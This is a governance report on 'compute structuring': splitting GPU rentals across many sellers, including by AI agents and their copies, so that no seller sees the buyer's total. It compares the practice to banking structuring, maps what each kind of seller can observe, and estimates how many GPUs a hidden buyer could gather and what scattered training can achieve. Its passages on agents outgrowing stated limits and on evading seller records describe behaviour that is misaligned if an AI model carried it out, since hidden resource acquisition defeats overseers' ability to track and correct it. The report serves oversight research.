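# Splitting compute purchases across many sellers so that no seller sees the total

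## What splitting compute purchases means, and why outsiders watch them

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or total operations. Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and many developers rent GPUs instead of buying them. Splitting compute purchases means renting from many sellers at the same time, so that each seller's records cover only a small part of what the buyer uses.

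Suppose a buyer starts the year with 8 GPUs, about what one server holds, and doubles that number every two months. After a year the buyer has 512. If they all come from one seller, the buyer's monthly use on that seller's books rises from about 5,800 GPU-hours to about 369,000, and somebody in sales or capacity planning will notice. Now suppose the buyer opens an account with a new seller each time it wants 8 more. At the end of the year it has 8 GPUs at each of 64 sellers, and each seller sees a small customer whose use has never changed. The buyer has still grown 64-fold, but the growth appears only in the pooled view, the total from adding all the sellers' records together.

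*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term compute structuring for a wider family of tactics, in which a developer divides or disguises AI work to avoid regulation. In the paper, the developer wants to stay under a legal threshold, such as the 10^26 operations above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The imaginary buyer's 512 GPUs would need about fifteen years to reach that threshold if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a fair assumption for Nvidia's widely used H100. A buyer of this size usually has no legal threshold to stay under, but splitting its purchases still hides its growth.

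### Renting chips, and what the seller knows

Developers rent compute to save money. The most advanced models need data centers with tens of thousands of chips, which are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The customer chooses the hardware type, number of machines and rental length, then runs its own software on the machines.

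To bill a customer, the seller has to know how many chips of which type the customer used and for how long. Many sellers also measure network traffic and power draw to maintain their equipment, but they don't normally look at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues argue that the non-confidential records are probably enough to work out how much compute a job consumed and whether it was training a model or running one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks billing and usage records as the most immediately available means of monitoring. But a buyer who splits a purchase across 64 sellers still appears in these records as 64 small customers, even when the records are accurate.

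Sellers also hold some information about who the customer is. The checks a seller uses to establish a customer's identity and ownership are called know your customer, or KYC, a term that comes from banking. Cloud companies already keep names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers, according to Seferis and Fist. The stricter version in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would add key personnel, the purpose of the work and the beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The owner matters most here because a card and an address identify only an account. Two accounts with different cards look like two customers until somebody establishes that one person owns or controls both.

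### Compute use as evidence about an agent

The buyer may be running an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Outsiders would like to know what goal the agent is pursuing but can't check directly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even an open model's weights, which anyone can inspect, reveal little, so observers have to infer goals from behavior, but two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

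Compute use is worth watching because an agent can't run without compute. Arbel and colleagues' resource constraint thesis holds that an agent needs money, energy and above all compute, whatever its goal. Suppose a deployer, the person or firm that puts an agent to work, describes it as a bounded-goal agent, meaning one configured to pursue a limited task, such as keeping a vending machine in stock, with limited resources. If the description is accurate, the agent's compute use should be modest and should level off. If the agent turns out to occupy 512 GPUs, the deployer needs to explain why.

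The limit on resources in that description predicts low compute use much better than the small task does. Arbel and colleagues expect agents with very different goals to find additional resources useful, and this applies to modest goals too. An agent that wants to be very sure the machine never runs out of crisps can always use one more GPU to recheck its forecasts or model the supplier's delays. Rising use is therefore good evidence that the limit has failed or never existed, but weaker evidence about what the agent ultimately wants.

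*SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI models, applies a similar standard. It puts a model in the role of a system administrator who should use no more access than the job requires, and it flags the model only when it exceeds that minimum. Under its definition, an agent can seek power while believing that it serves the goal it was given. It seems right to judge compute the same way, by how much a buyer acquires beyond what the task needs, because an observer can learn little from the absolute amount. But a GPU seller, unlike someone who designs a test, didn't write the task and doesn't know the minimum.

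Growth in compute purchases is ambiguous by itself. A deployer whose service attracts 64 times as many customers will need roughly 64 times the compute to serve them, even if every copy of the agent is as bounded as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has outgrown its stated limits, and that steep growth would show up in 90% of such cases but also in 30% of honest ones. Seeing steep growth should then raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify a question to the deployer but far from enough for an accusation. If steep growth were as common in honest cases as in the others, the estimate should stay at 10%.

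Better data would help separate the cases. For AI companies, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing the compute used for internal inference (running models for the company's own coding and research) with the compute used to serve outside customers. A shift toward internal use would suggest that AI is taking over more of the company's research, while growth in both would look like ordinary expansion. The same comparison would also work for a deployer whose agent is supposed to be bounded. But it requires the company's own accounts, and an outside seller knows only how much compute it rented out.

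Flat use in one seller's records is weaker evidence than growth. In the opening example, all 64 records are flat even though the total has risen 64-fold. A buyer whose total use is limited and one who splits purchases leave the same record at any given seller, so that record can't be used to tell them apart. Even a flat total is only partly reassuring, because a buyer can get more out of the same number of GPUs over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates from 2023 and 2024 that training a model to a given level of ability takes about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before.

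### Deployers, agents and ordinary customers

When the deployer splits the purchases, its own books contain a complete record, and only outsiders can't see the total. When an agent buys compute through its own account, the deployer may not see the total either.

KYC works poorly when the buyer is an AI agent. An agent has no body or passport, and it can copy itself, hand work to other agents and disappear when the job is done. Arbel and colleagues argue that law first needs "thin identity", a reliable link between each AI action and a responsible human, which they compare to KYC in finance. They propose the "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. It would hold the agent's assets, including compute, and sign every transaction with a cryptographic key so that a seller could check which A-corp was buying. The managing agent could give its helpers limited permissions,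 such as making purchases of up to $100.

A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit what a growing number of agents can spend in total. In the story that opens *How to Count AIs*, one agent creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection. If each copy may spend $100, together they can spend $1,700 at seventeen different sellers. A purchase can be split this way just because the agent divided the work, without any human or AI having decided to hide anything.

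Agents might also set up a new A-corp for every seller. Arbel and colleagues argue that registration fees, capital requirements and internal inconvenience would discourage this, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Their argument is convincing for a business that has no reason to create extra companies, but less so for a buyer that wants to stay out of sight and might tolerate 64 registrations to do so.

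Most buyers who use several sellers aren't hiding anything. They may be looking for a better price or a chip that another seller has run out of, or they may want to keep working when one cloud goes down. Heim and colleagues mention Anthropic's publicly announced relationships with both Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. An observer can therefore learn very little from the number of suppliers a customer has. Concealment differs from ordinary shopping in its purpose, and perhaps in whether the buyer is willing to use one name everywhere and state its total when asked. A seller that sees only a single 8-GPU account can't observe any of this.

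### Structuring and smurfing in banking

Banks have faced a version of this problem for more than fifty years. A bank must report each cash transaction of more than $10,000, according to *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations. The obvious way to avoid a report is to deposit the money in several smaller sums, which is called structuring. Smurfing is structuring through several people or accounts. AUSTRAC's *Financial Crime Guide* (2021), from Australia's financial intelligence agency, describes a smurf as a third party who deposits cash on behalf of whoever controls a money-laundering syndicate.

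US law partly addresses splitting by requiring banks to add up cash transactions. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation* rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 either in or out during one business day. The bank must count all its domestic branches together, and money that arrives over a weekend counts toward the next business day. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), confirms that banks do not have to add together deposits of $9,900 made on different days. A bank also does not have to count cash that the customer took to a different bank.

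A separate criminal offense covers splitting that the adding-up misses. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, 31 U.S.C. 5324, makes it a crime to structure a transaction with one or more financial institutions to evade the report, or to attempt or help with this, even if the money was obtained legally. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is breaking another US law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 within twelve months.

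The cash equivalent of the opening example is a person with $512,000 who deposits $8,000 at each of 64 banks on the same day. No bank has to file a currency report, because each receives only one deposit and it is too small to require one. Splitting the money this way is still a crime if the depositor did it to avoid the reports. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, states that the sums need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day for this to be a crime.

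The bank's remaining tool is the suspicious activity report, which it must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that the customer is dodging the rules. According to FFIEC, a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday may be structuring, but the bank should not assume so without looking at the account's history. FinCEN (2025) and four other federal regulators likewise said in October that closeness to the threshold does not by itself oblige a bank to report anything. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets banks share their suspicions with one another.

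This kind of reporting is expensive. Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million currency reports in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), which also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The letter argues for higher thresholds, so it emphasizes waste, but the figures are still a reason to be wary of setting a low reporting threshold for GPU rentals. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since Congress created the system, though *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September 2026 that the administration was moving toward looser reporting rules.

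The cash-reporting threshold has been lowered for some businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires currency exchanges, check cashers and similar businesses there to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 1, 2027. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be keeping transactions under $1,000, so officials apparently expect people to split transactions to avoid the lower threshold too.

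### Where the comparison with cash breaks down

Seferis and Fist themselves draw the parallel with structuring. It accurately describes what each seller can see, but it fits GPUs less well because splitting them up can make them less useful. A depositor who spreads $512,000 over 64 banks can still spend it as if it had never been divided, whereas eight GPUs in each of 64 places are not always as useful as 512 in one building. In conventional large-scale training, groups of chips exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step, which is why operators pack them together and connect them with very fast links. Other work, such as answering separate customers' requests, is much easier to divide. A buyer who splits purchases may therefore lose a lot of usefulness or hardly any, depending on the job, and a pooled total of 512 GPUs is an upper limit on what the buyer can do with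 them at once.

Unlike money, compute also can't be saved for later. An unused GPU-hour is lost, so any total has to cover a specific period. Banks can use the business day, but the right period for compute is harder to choose. A buyer who runs 8 GPUs for 64 months uses as many GPU-hours as one who runs 512 GPUs for one month, but only the second has had anything like the growth that outsiders worry about.

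The largest difference from splitting bank deposits is that splitting compute purchases is generally not an offense in itself. A buyer who lies about its identity may commit fraud, and one who rents on behalf of a sanctioned company may also break the law, but the offense is the lie or the forbidden customer, regardless of the number of sellers. A bank clerk who recognizes a split deposit has found a possible crime and can report it to an agency on a standard form. A GPU seller who somehow guessed that a small customer had 63 other suppliers would not, on those facts alone, have evidence of a crime.

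## Who sells computing power and what each seller can see

Each of the 64 sellers in the opening example owned its GPUs and rented them directly to the buyer, so it had a complete record of its own small share. In the real market, a rental often passes through one or more other companies, and each of them keeps only part of the record.

One piece of the purchase in that example is 8 GPUs for a month. The buyer could rent them from a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or from a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. A reseller could buy the capacity from one of these companies and resell it to the buyer, or a broker could introduce the buyer to a cloud company and have no further role. A GPU marketplace would match the buyer with one of many independent owners, usually called hosts. A decentralized compute network also matches buyers with hosts, but it runs some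 or all of its matching and payments through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can usually read. The table shows the typical arrangement for each, though contracts vary.

| Rented through | Who holds the contract and takes payment | Who owns the machine | Who knows the customer's identity | Who knows the chip-hours | Who can measure network traffic | Who can see growth |
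|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The cloud | Usually the cloud, sometimes a neocloud | The cloud | The cloud | The cloud, or the neocloud it leases from | The cloud |
| Neocloud | The neocloud | Usually the neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud |
| Reseller | The reseller | A cloud or neocloud | The reseller | The reseller for each customer, the owner for the reseller as a whole | The owner | The reseller |
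| Broker | The cloud that the broker finds | That cloud | The cloud, and usually the broker | The cloud | The cloud | The cloud |
| GPU marketplace | Usually the marketplace, which pays the host | An independent host | The marketplace | The marketplace for each account, the host for its own machine | The host, for its own machine | The marketplace, for each account |
| Decentralized network | A provider holds the lease, and software collects and releases the money | An independent provider | Possibly nobody, since the ledger holds only a wallet address | Anyone who adds up the leases, if the ledger is public | The provider, for its own machine | Anyone, for each address |

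### Clouds and neoclouds

A direct rental loses the least information because one company signs the contract, sends the bill and runs the machines. It can watch a customer grow from 8 GPUs to 512 as long as the customer stays with it. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can falsify much of the information about who they are, but can hardly alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long. Power and network measurements are harder to fake than identity but easier than rental records, because a customer can change them by running the job differently, though this would probably slow the job. A divided buyer's total is therefore hard to calculate even when each seller's record of amounts is reliable, since matching those records across sellers depends on the buyer's identity.

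How well a seller knows its customer also depends on the size of the deal. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also helps arrange rentals, divides the market by contract length. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year contracts, where large clusters have about 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more. The lab often influences the cluster's design. It also tends to rent bare machines and manage most of the software itself, so the seller may know the lab very well but know little about what it runs.

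For rentals of under three months, the seller usually posts a fixed price and changes it only occasionally, so there is little to negotiate. A buyer who wanted 8 GPUs from each of many sellers would probably use these short rentals, where sellers have the least reason to get to know their customers.

### Resellers and brokers

When a customer buys through a reseller, the records of its use are split between the reseller and the upstream cloud. For example, dstack sells capacity from several clouds, and under its terms dstack, not the upstream cloud, bills the customer. Suppose a reseller rents 512 GPUs from a neocloud and serves 64 customers with 8 each. If one customer grows to 256 GPUs while 31 others leave, the neocloud still sees only the reseller renting 512. The reseller can see the growth, but only the neocloud has the power and traffic measurements unless the reseller runs its own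 monitoring software on the machines.

Sometimes the owner may not know that a renter is reselling. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided their clusters and sublet the parts. This is hearsay and doesn't show how common subletting is, but subletting would be expected when GPUs are scarce and a lease is worth more than its holder pays for it.

Large clouds also resell computing power. SemiAnalysis describes some that lease whole clusters from neoclouds and sell the capacity to AI labs. They do this because a neocloud can borrow on better terms when its tenant is a very creditworthy company, and the large cloud takes a share of the revenue. Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) gives Microsoft as an example of a large cloud that buys neocloud capacity.

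Anyone who pools sellers' records has to account for resale chains, because the same GPU-hours appear in the owner's records under the reseller's name and in the reseller's records under the customer's name. Adding the two would count 512 GPUs as 1,024. Dropping the reseller's records would correct the total but lose the customer's name.

A broker has only a customer's request, which may not have led to a rental, while the cloud provider has the full record of any rental that follows. Nvidia, for example, runs a service that matches customers with its cloud partners, and its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* state that Nvidia is not a party to any resulting contract. A request could still be informative, because a buyer who plans to use several sellers may tell the broker how much computing power it wants in total.

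Nvidia may be getting a wider view in its other role as a chip maker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has verbally told its cloud partners worldwide to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese companies. Nvidia had not confirmed this. It also reportedly requires providers in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking to become partners. Tracking could give a chip maker information about machines at many sellers, but the customers' names would still have to come from whoever rents the machines out.

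### GPU marketplaces

Hosts on a computing marketplace range from people with one gaming PC to professional data centers. A host lists a machine at a price, a renter picks it, and the job starts in an isolated environment on the host's hardware. The marketplace charges the renter and pays the host, and the two may never learn each other's names.

Some services can strictly isolate a job from the owner of the machine running it. Salad rents out gaming PCs while their owners aren't using them. According to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*, each job runs in a virtual machine, which software separates from the rest of the computer. If anything on the host tries to get in, the software destroys the job's environment and blacklists the machine. The owner can still tell that the graphics card is busy and could measure its power use and the data going in and out, but shouldn't be able to read the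 job. Far Labs, a startup in Abu Dhabi, splits a model into pieces and runs them on several people's machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, so each owner has only a fragment of the work.

Renters don't learn much about hosts either. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of GPU clouds, found that Vast.ai, a large marketplace, generally identified the host behind a listing only by country. SF Compute works more like an exchange. Its listed contracts specify the price, start time, number of servers, duration, region and type of machine, but not the buyer, which makes sense because any buyer should be able to take the contract.

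The marketplace company sees far more than its hosts. If a buyer rents 512 GPUs from 64 hosts through one account, each host sees one small job, but the marketplace sees all 512 GPUs. The total is hidden from the marketplace only if the buyer also divides the purchase among accounts or companies. Some sellers can see across two parts of the market. RunPod, for example, combines capacity from data-center partners and independent hosts it has vetted, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

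### How a decentralized network handles a rental

In a decentralized network, software does most of what a marketplace company would do. Akash Network is one of the better documented examples. Its *Providers & Leases* explains that providers first register their capacity and prices on the network's blockchain, and its *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a rental from start to finish.

The renter submits a deposit and a request that describes the hardware it needs and the most it will pay. The software puts the deposit in escrow, an account from which it pays the provider as the job runs, and opens an order for about five minutes. Providers bid at or below the maximum price, typically within two minutes. When the renter accepts a bid, the software creates a lease and the provider reserves the machine. The renter then sends detailed instructions for the job, called a manifest, directly to the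 provider. The manifest never appears on the blockchain.

The renter pays continuously from a deposit. The blockchain adds a block, or batch of records, about every six seconds, and the provider earns a fixed amount per block. At one cent per block, a lease costs $6 an hour, or $144 a day. A deposit of $1,008 would last a week, and a renter who closed the lease after five days would get $288 back. If the deposit runs out, the lease closes and the job stops.

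Akash records deployments, orders, bids and leases on its blockchain, so much of what a private marketplace keeps in its own books is public. Akash Network's *Application Layer* includes a command that looks up a lease by the renter's address, the deployment number and the provider. An outsider could in principle collect every lease under one address and add up how many GPUs were reserved and for how long, which nobody outside a private cloud can do for that cloud's customers.

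Such a total measures reserved capacity, so it would count a machine that sat idle for a week the same as one that ran at full capacity. It also doesn't show what the job was. According to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, an older page, the public record contains only a hash of the manifest, a short code that can be used to check whether a copy of the manifest matches the original but not to reconstruct it.

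The biggest gap is identity, because the ledger identifies a renter only by a wallet address. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that the amounts and addresses in cryptocurrency transactions are usually public, but the names behind them are not. Businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or hold the keys to customers' wallets can sometimes link a name to an address, because regulators often require them to identify their customers. Akash renters can also buy credit with a card, which should leave a record with the payment company. But some users will avoid all of these services, and a buyer with 64 addresses would look like 64 small renters, just as a buyer with 64 accounts at private sellers would.

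These networks won't necessarily keep public lease records either. Akash has approved a move to another blockchain, Solana, which CoinMarketCap's *What is Akash Network (AKT)?* (2026) could not confirm as complete in mid-November. Other blockchains may have no leases to record. Pearl, for example, pays people for doing calculations they choose themselves, so its ledger can't show who rented what.

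### What sellers check

Sellers have a commercial reason to check that customers can pay, so the checks tend to vary with the size of the deal and the method of payment. Before signing a multi-year contract, a cloud or neocloud has to find out whether the customer will still be able to pay at the end of it. For a small self-service account, a working card may be enough. Heim and colleagues list government identity documents and tax numbers among the information that cloud providers may hold. For customers who want enough compute to train the most advanced models, they suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on the beneficial owner. A buyer that split its purchases across sellers would avoid such a check because none of its accounts would be big enough to trigger it.

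A reseller checks its own customers, and the hardware's owner usually has to rely on those checks. A marketplace has to vet hosts as well as renters, and a host with unreliable hardware may be a bigger concern than a renter with an odd name. A decentralized network's software typically verifies a digital signature and a balance, which shows that someone controls the address but doesn't identify them. Companies that offer card payments or a website on top of the network may check more.

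Prepayment probably explains a lot of this. A seller paid before the job runs takes little financial risk, so it has little reason of its own to ask who the customer is, even if the law requires it.

### The size of each part of the market

Data-center GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, are the chips in professional facilities. Companies mostly rent them out in large blocks. CoreWeave, a neocloud, had more than 250,000 GPUs in 33 data centers in 2025, according to Activant Capital. Import AI (2025) reported plans for CoreWeave to build a single cluster of 40,000 GPUs for the AI startup Poolside. Comparable counts for the large clouds are harder to find, but Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle, one of those clouds.

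Many smaller companies also sell computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes a sample of advertised H100 prices from 34 providers in one week of October. Attwood's *Telecoms operator GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) tracker 1H 2026* (2026) lists 33 telecoms operators that have started renting out GPUs. Neither is a full count of the market.

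Marketplaces are much smaller than the big neoclouds. Vast.ai (2026), in *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex*, reported in March that it had nearly 20,000 GPUs on 5,000 machines from more than 1,000 hosts, and over 14,000 paying customers a month. The GPU figure includes both data-center chips and consumer gaming cards, and is much larger than the number a renter can get on a given day. On May 31, Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found 10 offers there for the main type of H100 and 20 for the older A100, though one offer can include several GPUs.

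The most quoted figure for consumer GPUs is Salad's. Tom's Hardware reported that Salad listed more than 60,000 daily active consumer GPUs, but Salad's homepage put the number at just over 16,000 in November 2026. The network may have shrunk, or the two figures may count different things. The homepage also mentions 450,000 GPUs, which is the total that have contributed since 2018. None of these figures measures how many GPUs were running a customer's job at a given moment. Civitai, an image-generation site, runs on more than 600 of Salad's GPUs, which is better evidence of customer use.

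Akash Network is smaller still. It claimed more than 1,000 deployed GPUs in 2025, but Indiebuidl's blog post *Akash Network AKT* (2026), citing the network's own data, reported only 249 in June 2026, with 119 in use. AMBCrypto (2026) gave a similar total of 217. The network could grow, because it began accepting home computers with high-end gaming cards in February (Akash, 2026).

The lease figures also point to small jobs. TokenPost, citing research by Messari, reports 43,540 new leases in the first quarter of 2026 but an average of only 583 active at once. This implies that a typical lease lasted a little over a day. Revenue for the quarter was $253,250, or about 20 cents per lease per hour. Renting an H100 costs more than ten times that, so most of these leases must have been for something cheaper.

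### Pearl's 320,000 GPUs

The largest estimate for scattered hardware, by far, is for Pearl, a blockchain that its backers promoted as running AI models and securing its own ledger with the same calculations. Basu estimated that in late spring 2026 Pearl's computing rate matched that of about 320,000 GPUs, each roughly equivalent to an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. At the speeds Basu gives, one H100 is as fast as seven to nine of these. Basu also sorted 8,012 machines in one group of miners by speed. Fewer than 4% were at least as fast as an H100, and most appeared to be consumer cards, though the method can't tell an RTX 3090 from an A100.

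The Pearl network doesn't seem to have done any useful AI work. Pearl rewards miners for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is also most of what an AI model does, but it doesn't check where the numbers come from. Basu generated 20 proofs from random numbers, and all 20 passed Pearl's verification software. A pool on the live network later accepted 44 results from miners that Basu built to use random numbers. The most widely used mining program contained no trace of common AI software and used much less memory than a language model of the relevant size would. This is strong evidence about that program, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the whole network produced nothing useful, since miners could choose to use real data, though the rewards gave them no reason to.

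Miners run the 320,000 cards for themselves, and there is no way to send a job to all of them, so a renter can't count them as available capacity. But Basu found that every machine in the sample could run AI models, and the miners had joined because mining paid. A buyer who paid more than mining does could presumably attract some of them.

Pearl was also an unplanned test of what happens when someone suddenly rents many scattered GPUs. In the two weeks after a popular mining program came out in May, the share of cheaper GPUs in use on Vast.ai rose from 57% to 94%, and their prices rose by 38%. Basu estimates that there were about 2,000 such machines, so the number of spare ones would have fallen from around 860 to 120. Prices for data-center GPUs rose by only 15%, and Basu attributes the difference of 23 percentage points to mining, assuming both prices would otherwise have moved together.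 If that is roughly right, a single hidden buyer who rented the same 740 machines would also have pushed up prices, and observers could have noticed the buying even if they couldn't identify the buyer.

### How much a buyer could assemble

A buyer who splits purchases can hide a total roughly equal to the number of sellers multiplied by the largest purchase that looks ordinary to each. Buying 8 GPUs from each of the 34 H100 providers in the October sample would give the buyer 272. Larger orders may look ordinary too, since Sacra reports that RunPod customers can request clusters of up to 64 H100s. Buying 64 from each provider would bring the total to 2,176.

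Spare capacity could easily run out first. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped renting single servers. By October, H100 rental prices were 35% higher than in January and prices for the newer H200 were 160% higher, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

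The market then loosened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* cites a 10% fall in contract prices that month for two of Nvidia's recent chips, the B300 and GB300. It also quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was trying to rent GPUs, saying that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little, and rising for large blocks with good networking. Musk had an interest in talking prices down, but if he was right, the capacity that suits a buyer splitting purchases across sellers was getting cheaper.

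Counting sellers also overstates the number of separate machines, because a reseller and a neocloud may both be offering the same idle server. Several of a buyer's small rentals could therefore end up in one owner's data center under different resellers' names, without the owner or any of the resellers realizing it.

Renting 512 H100s costs about $1 million a month at the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour, or about $1.3 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. One month of that spending on Akash would be around four times what the whole network earned from leases in the first quarter, and the buyer would need twice as many GPUs as the network had in June.

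Based on these figures, a well-funded buyer could probably collect several hundred data-center GPUs without looking unusual to any one seller, and perhaps one or two thousand when demand is weak. A few thousand consumer cards also seem possible, but only a handful of platforms have that many, so the buyer would have to place large orders or open several accounts at each. These are rough estimates from incomplete counts, and unadvertised capacity could raise them. Tens of thousands of data-center GPUs, as in the clusters that AI labs lease, seem out of reach because the buyer would have to negotiate with a few large sellers, who will want to know who will pay.

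## Which AI work can run on scattered chips

A buyer with 8 GPUs at each of 64 sellers has 512 GPUs in total, but how much they can do together depends on how much data the groups of 8 have to send each other. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in the same data center. Servers at different sellers have to use the internet, where even a good connection carries only 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) a second.

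The buyer could use all 64 sites for one training run, move a training run from one seller to the next, or run a separate copy of a finished model at each site. A shared training run needs by far the most communication, and separate copies need almost none.

### One training run at many sites

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each chip works through a batch of text, makes a small improvement to the weights and shares it with all the other chips before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this can happen several times a second.

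The simplest way to divide the work between sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text, and after every step the sites average their changes so that the copies stay identical.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. An update the size of the model is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits, and takes about 19 minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the GPUs spend less than 1% of their time computing, and a run that should take a month would take more than nine years. If the sites exchange updates only every 500 steps, the GPUs compute for 83 minutes and then wait for 19, which adds about 22% to the length of the run. The wait could disappear if the GPUs kept computing during the transfer.

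The 22% delay assumes that each site sends its update once and receives the average at the same time. In ring all-reduce, a common averaging method, each site sends nearly twice the size of the model when there are many sites, so the delay would be about 44%. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works through a harder case, with 100 billion parameters of 4 bytes each, three sites and steps of only one second. The sites would compute for about 8 minutes and then spend 1.18 hours exchanging data. For a model of that size, the sites have to make their updates smaller as well as exchange them less often.

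### Low-communication training

Sites can't simply skip most of the exchanges, because their copies drift apart and averaging very different copies gives a poor model. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces this problem by using two optimizers, the rules that turn the results of training into new weights. All sites start with the same weights, and each trains alone for up to 500 steps with an ordinary optimizer. Each site then calculates how far its weights have moved and sends the difference. A second optimizer uses the average difference to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result. In its simplest form the update is:

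new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

If α is 1, this averages the sites' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives a large improvement over plain averaging.

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) scaled the method to 1.1 billion parameters, using four groups of GPUs on different continents with links of 127 to 935 megabits a second. Each group worked alone for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges.

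Newer methods also shrink the updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each site send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller than full 32-bit ones. Each site added whatever it didn't send to its next update, so the information arrived late but wasn't lost. A site could send a compressed update for the 70-billion-parameter model in about 15 seconds instead of 19 minutes, though it would also have to download the updates from all the other sites.

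Training across more sites tends to make each GPU-hour less effective, even when the links are fast enough. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a run on eight sites needs 1.5 times as many operations as a run on one site to produce an equally good model, which is like losing a third of the compute. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. For 64 sites the same trend gives about 2.25, so the buyer's 512 GPUs would train a model about as well as 230 at one site.

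That could be too pessimistic for large models. Epoch AI took the figure from a 2025 study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues, which also found that the method works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues later matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Neither study tested a 70-billion-parameter model across 64 sites, so the 230 is only a rough guess.

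### The largest runs over the internet

A standard estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The table applies this estimate to three runs. The figures for INTELLECT-1, by the startup Prime Intellect, and for Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for Pluralis-8B come from Avraham and colleagues.

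| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | GPUs computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Updates from up to 20 groups used in each round, usually with 8 B200s per group | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time |
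| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% as much text per unit of computing power as H100s in one place |

Covenant-72B is the closest real case to a buyer with 8 GPUs at each of many sellers. Its groups alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* dates the start of the run to September 12, 2025, and Lidin and colleagues described the finished model in March 2026. In one data center, 512 H100s could do the same number of operations as the full run in about 27 days.

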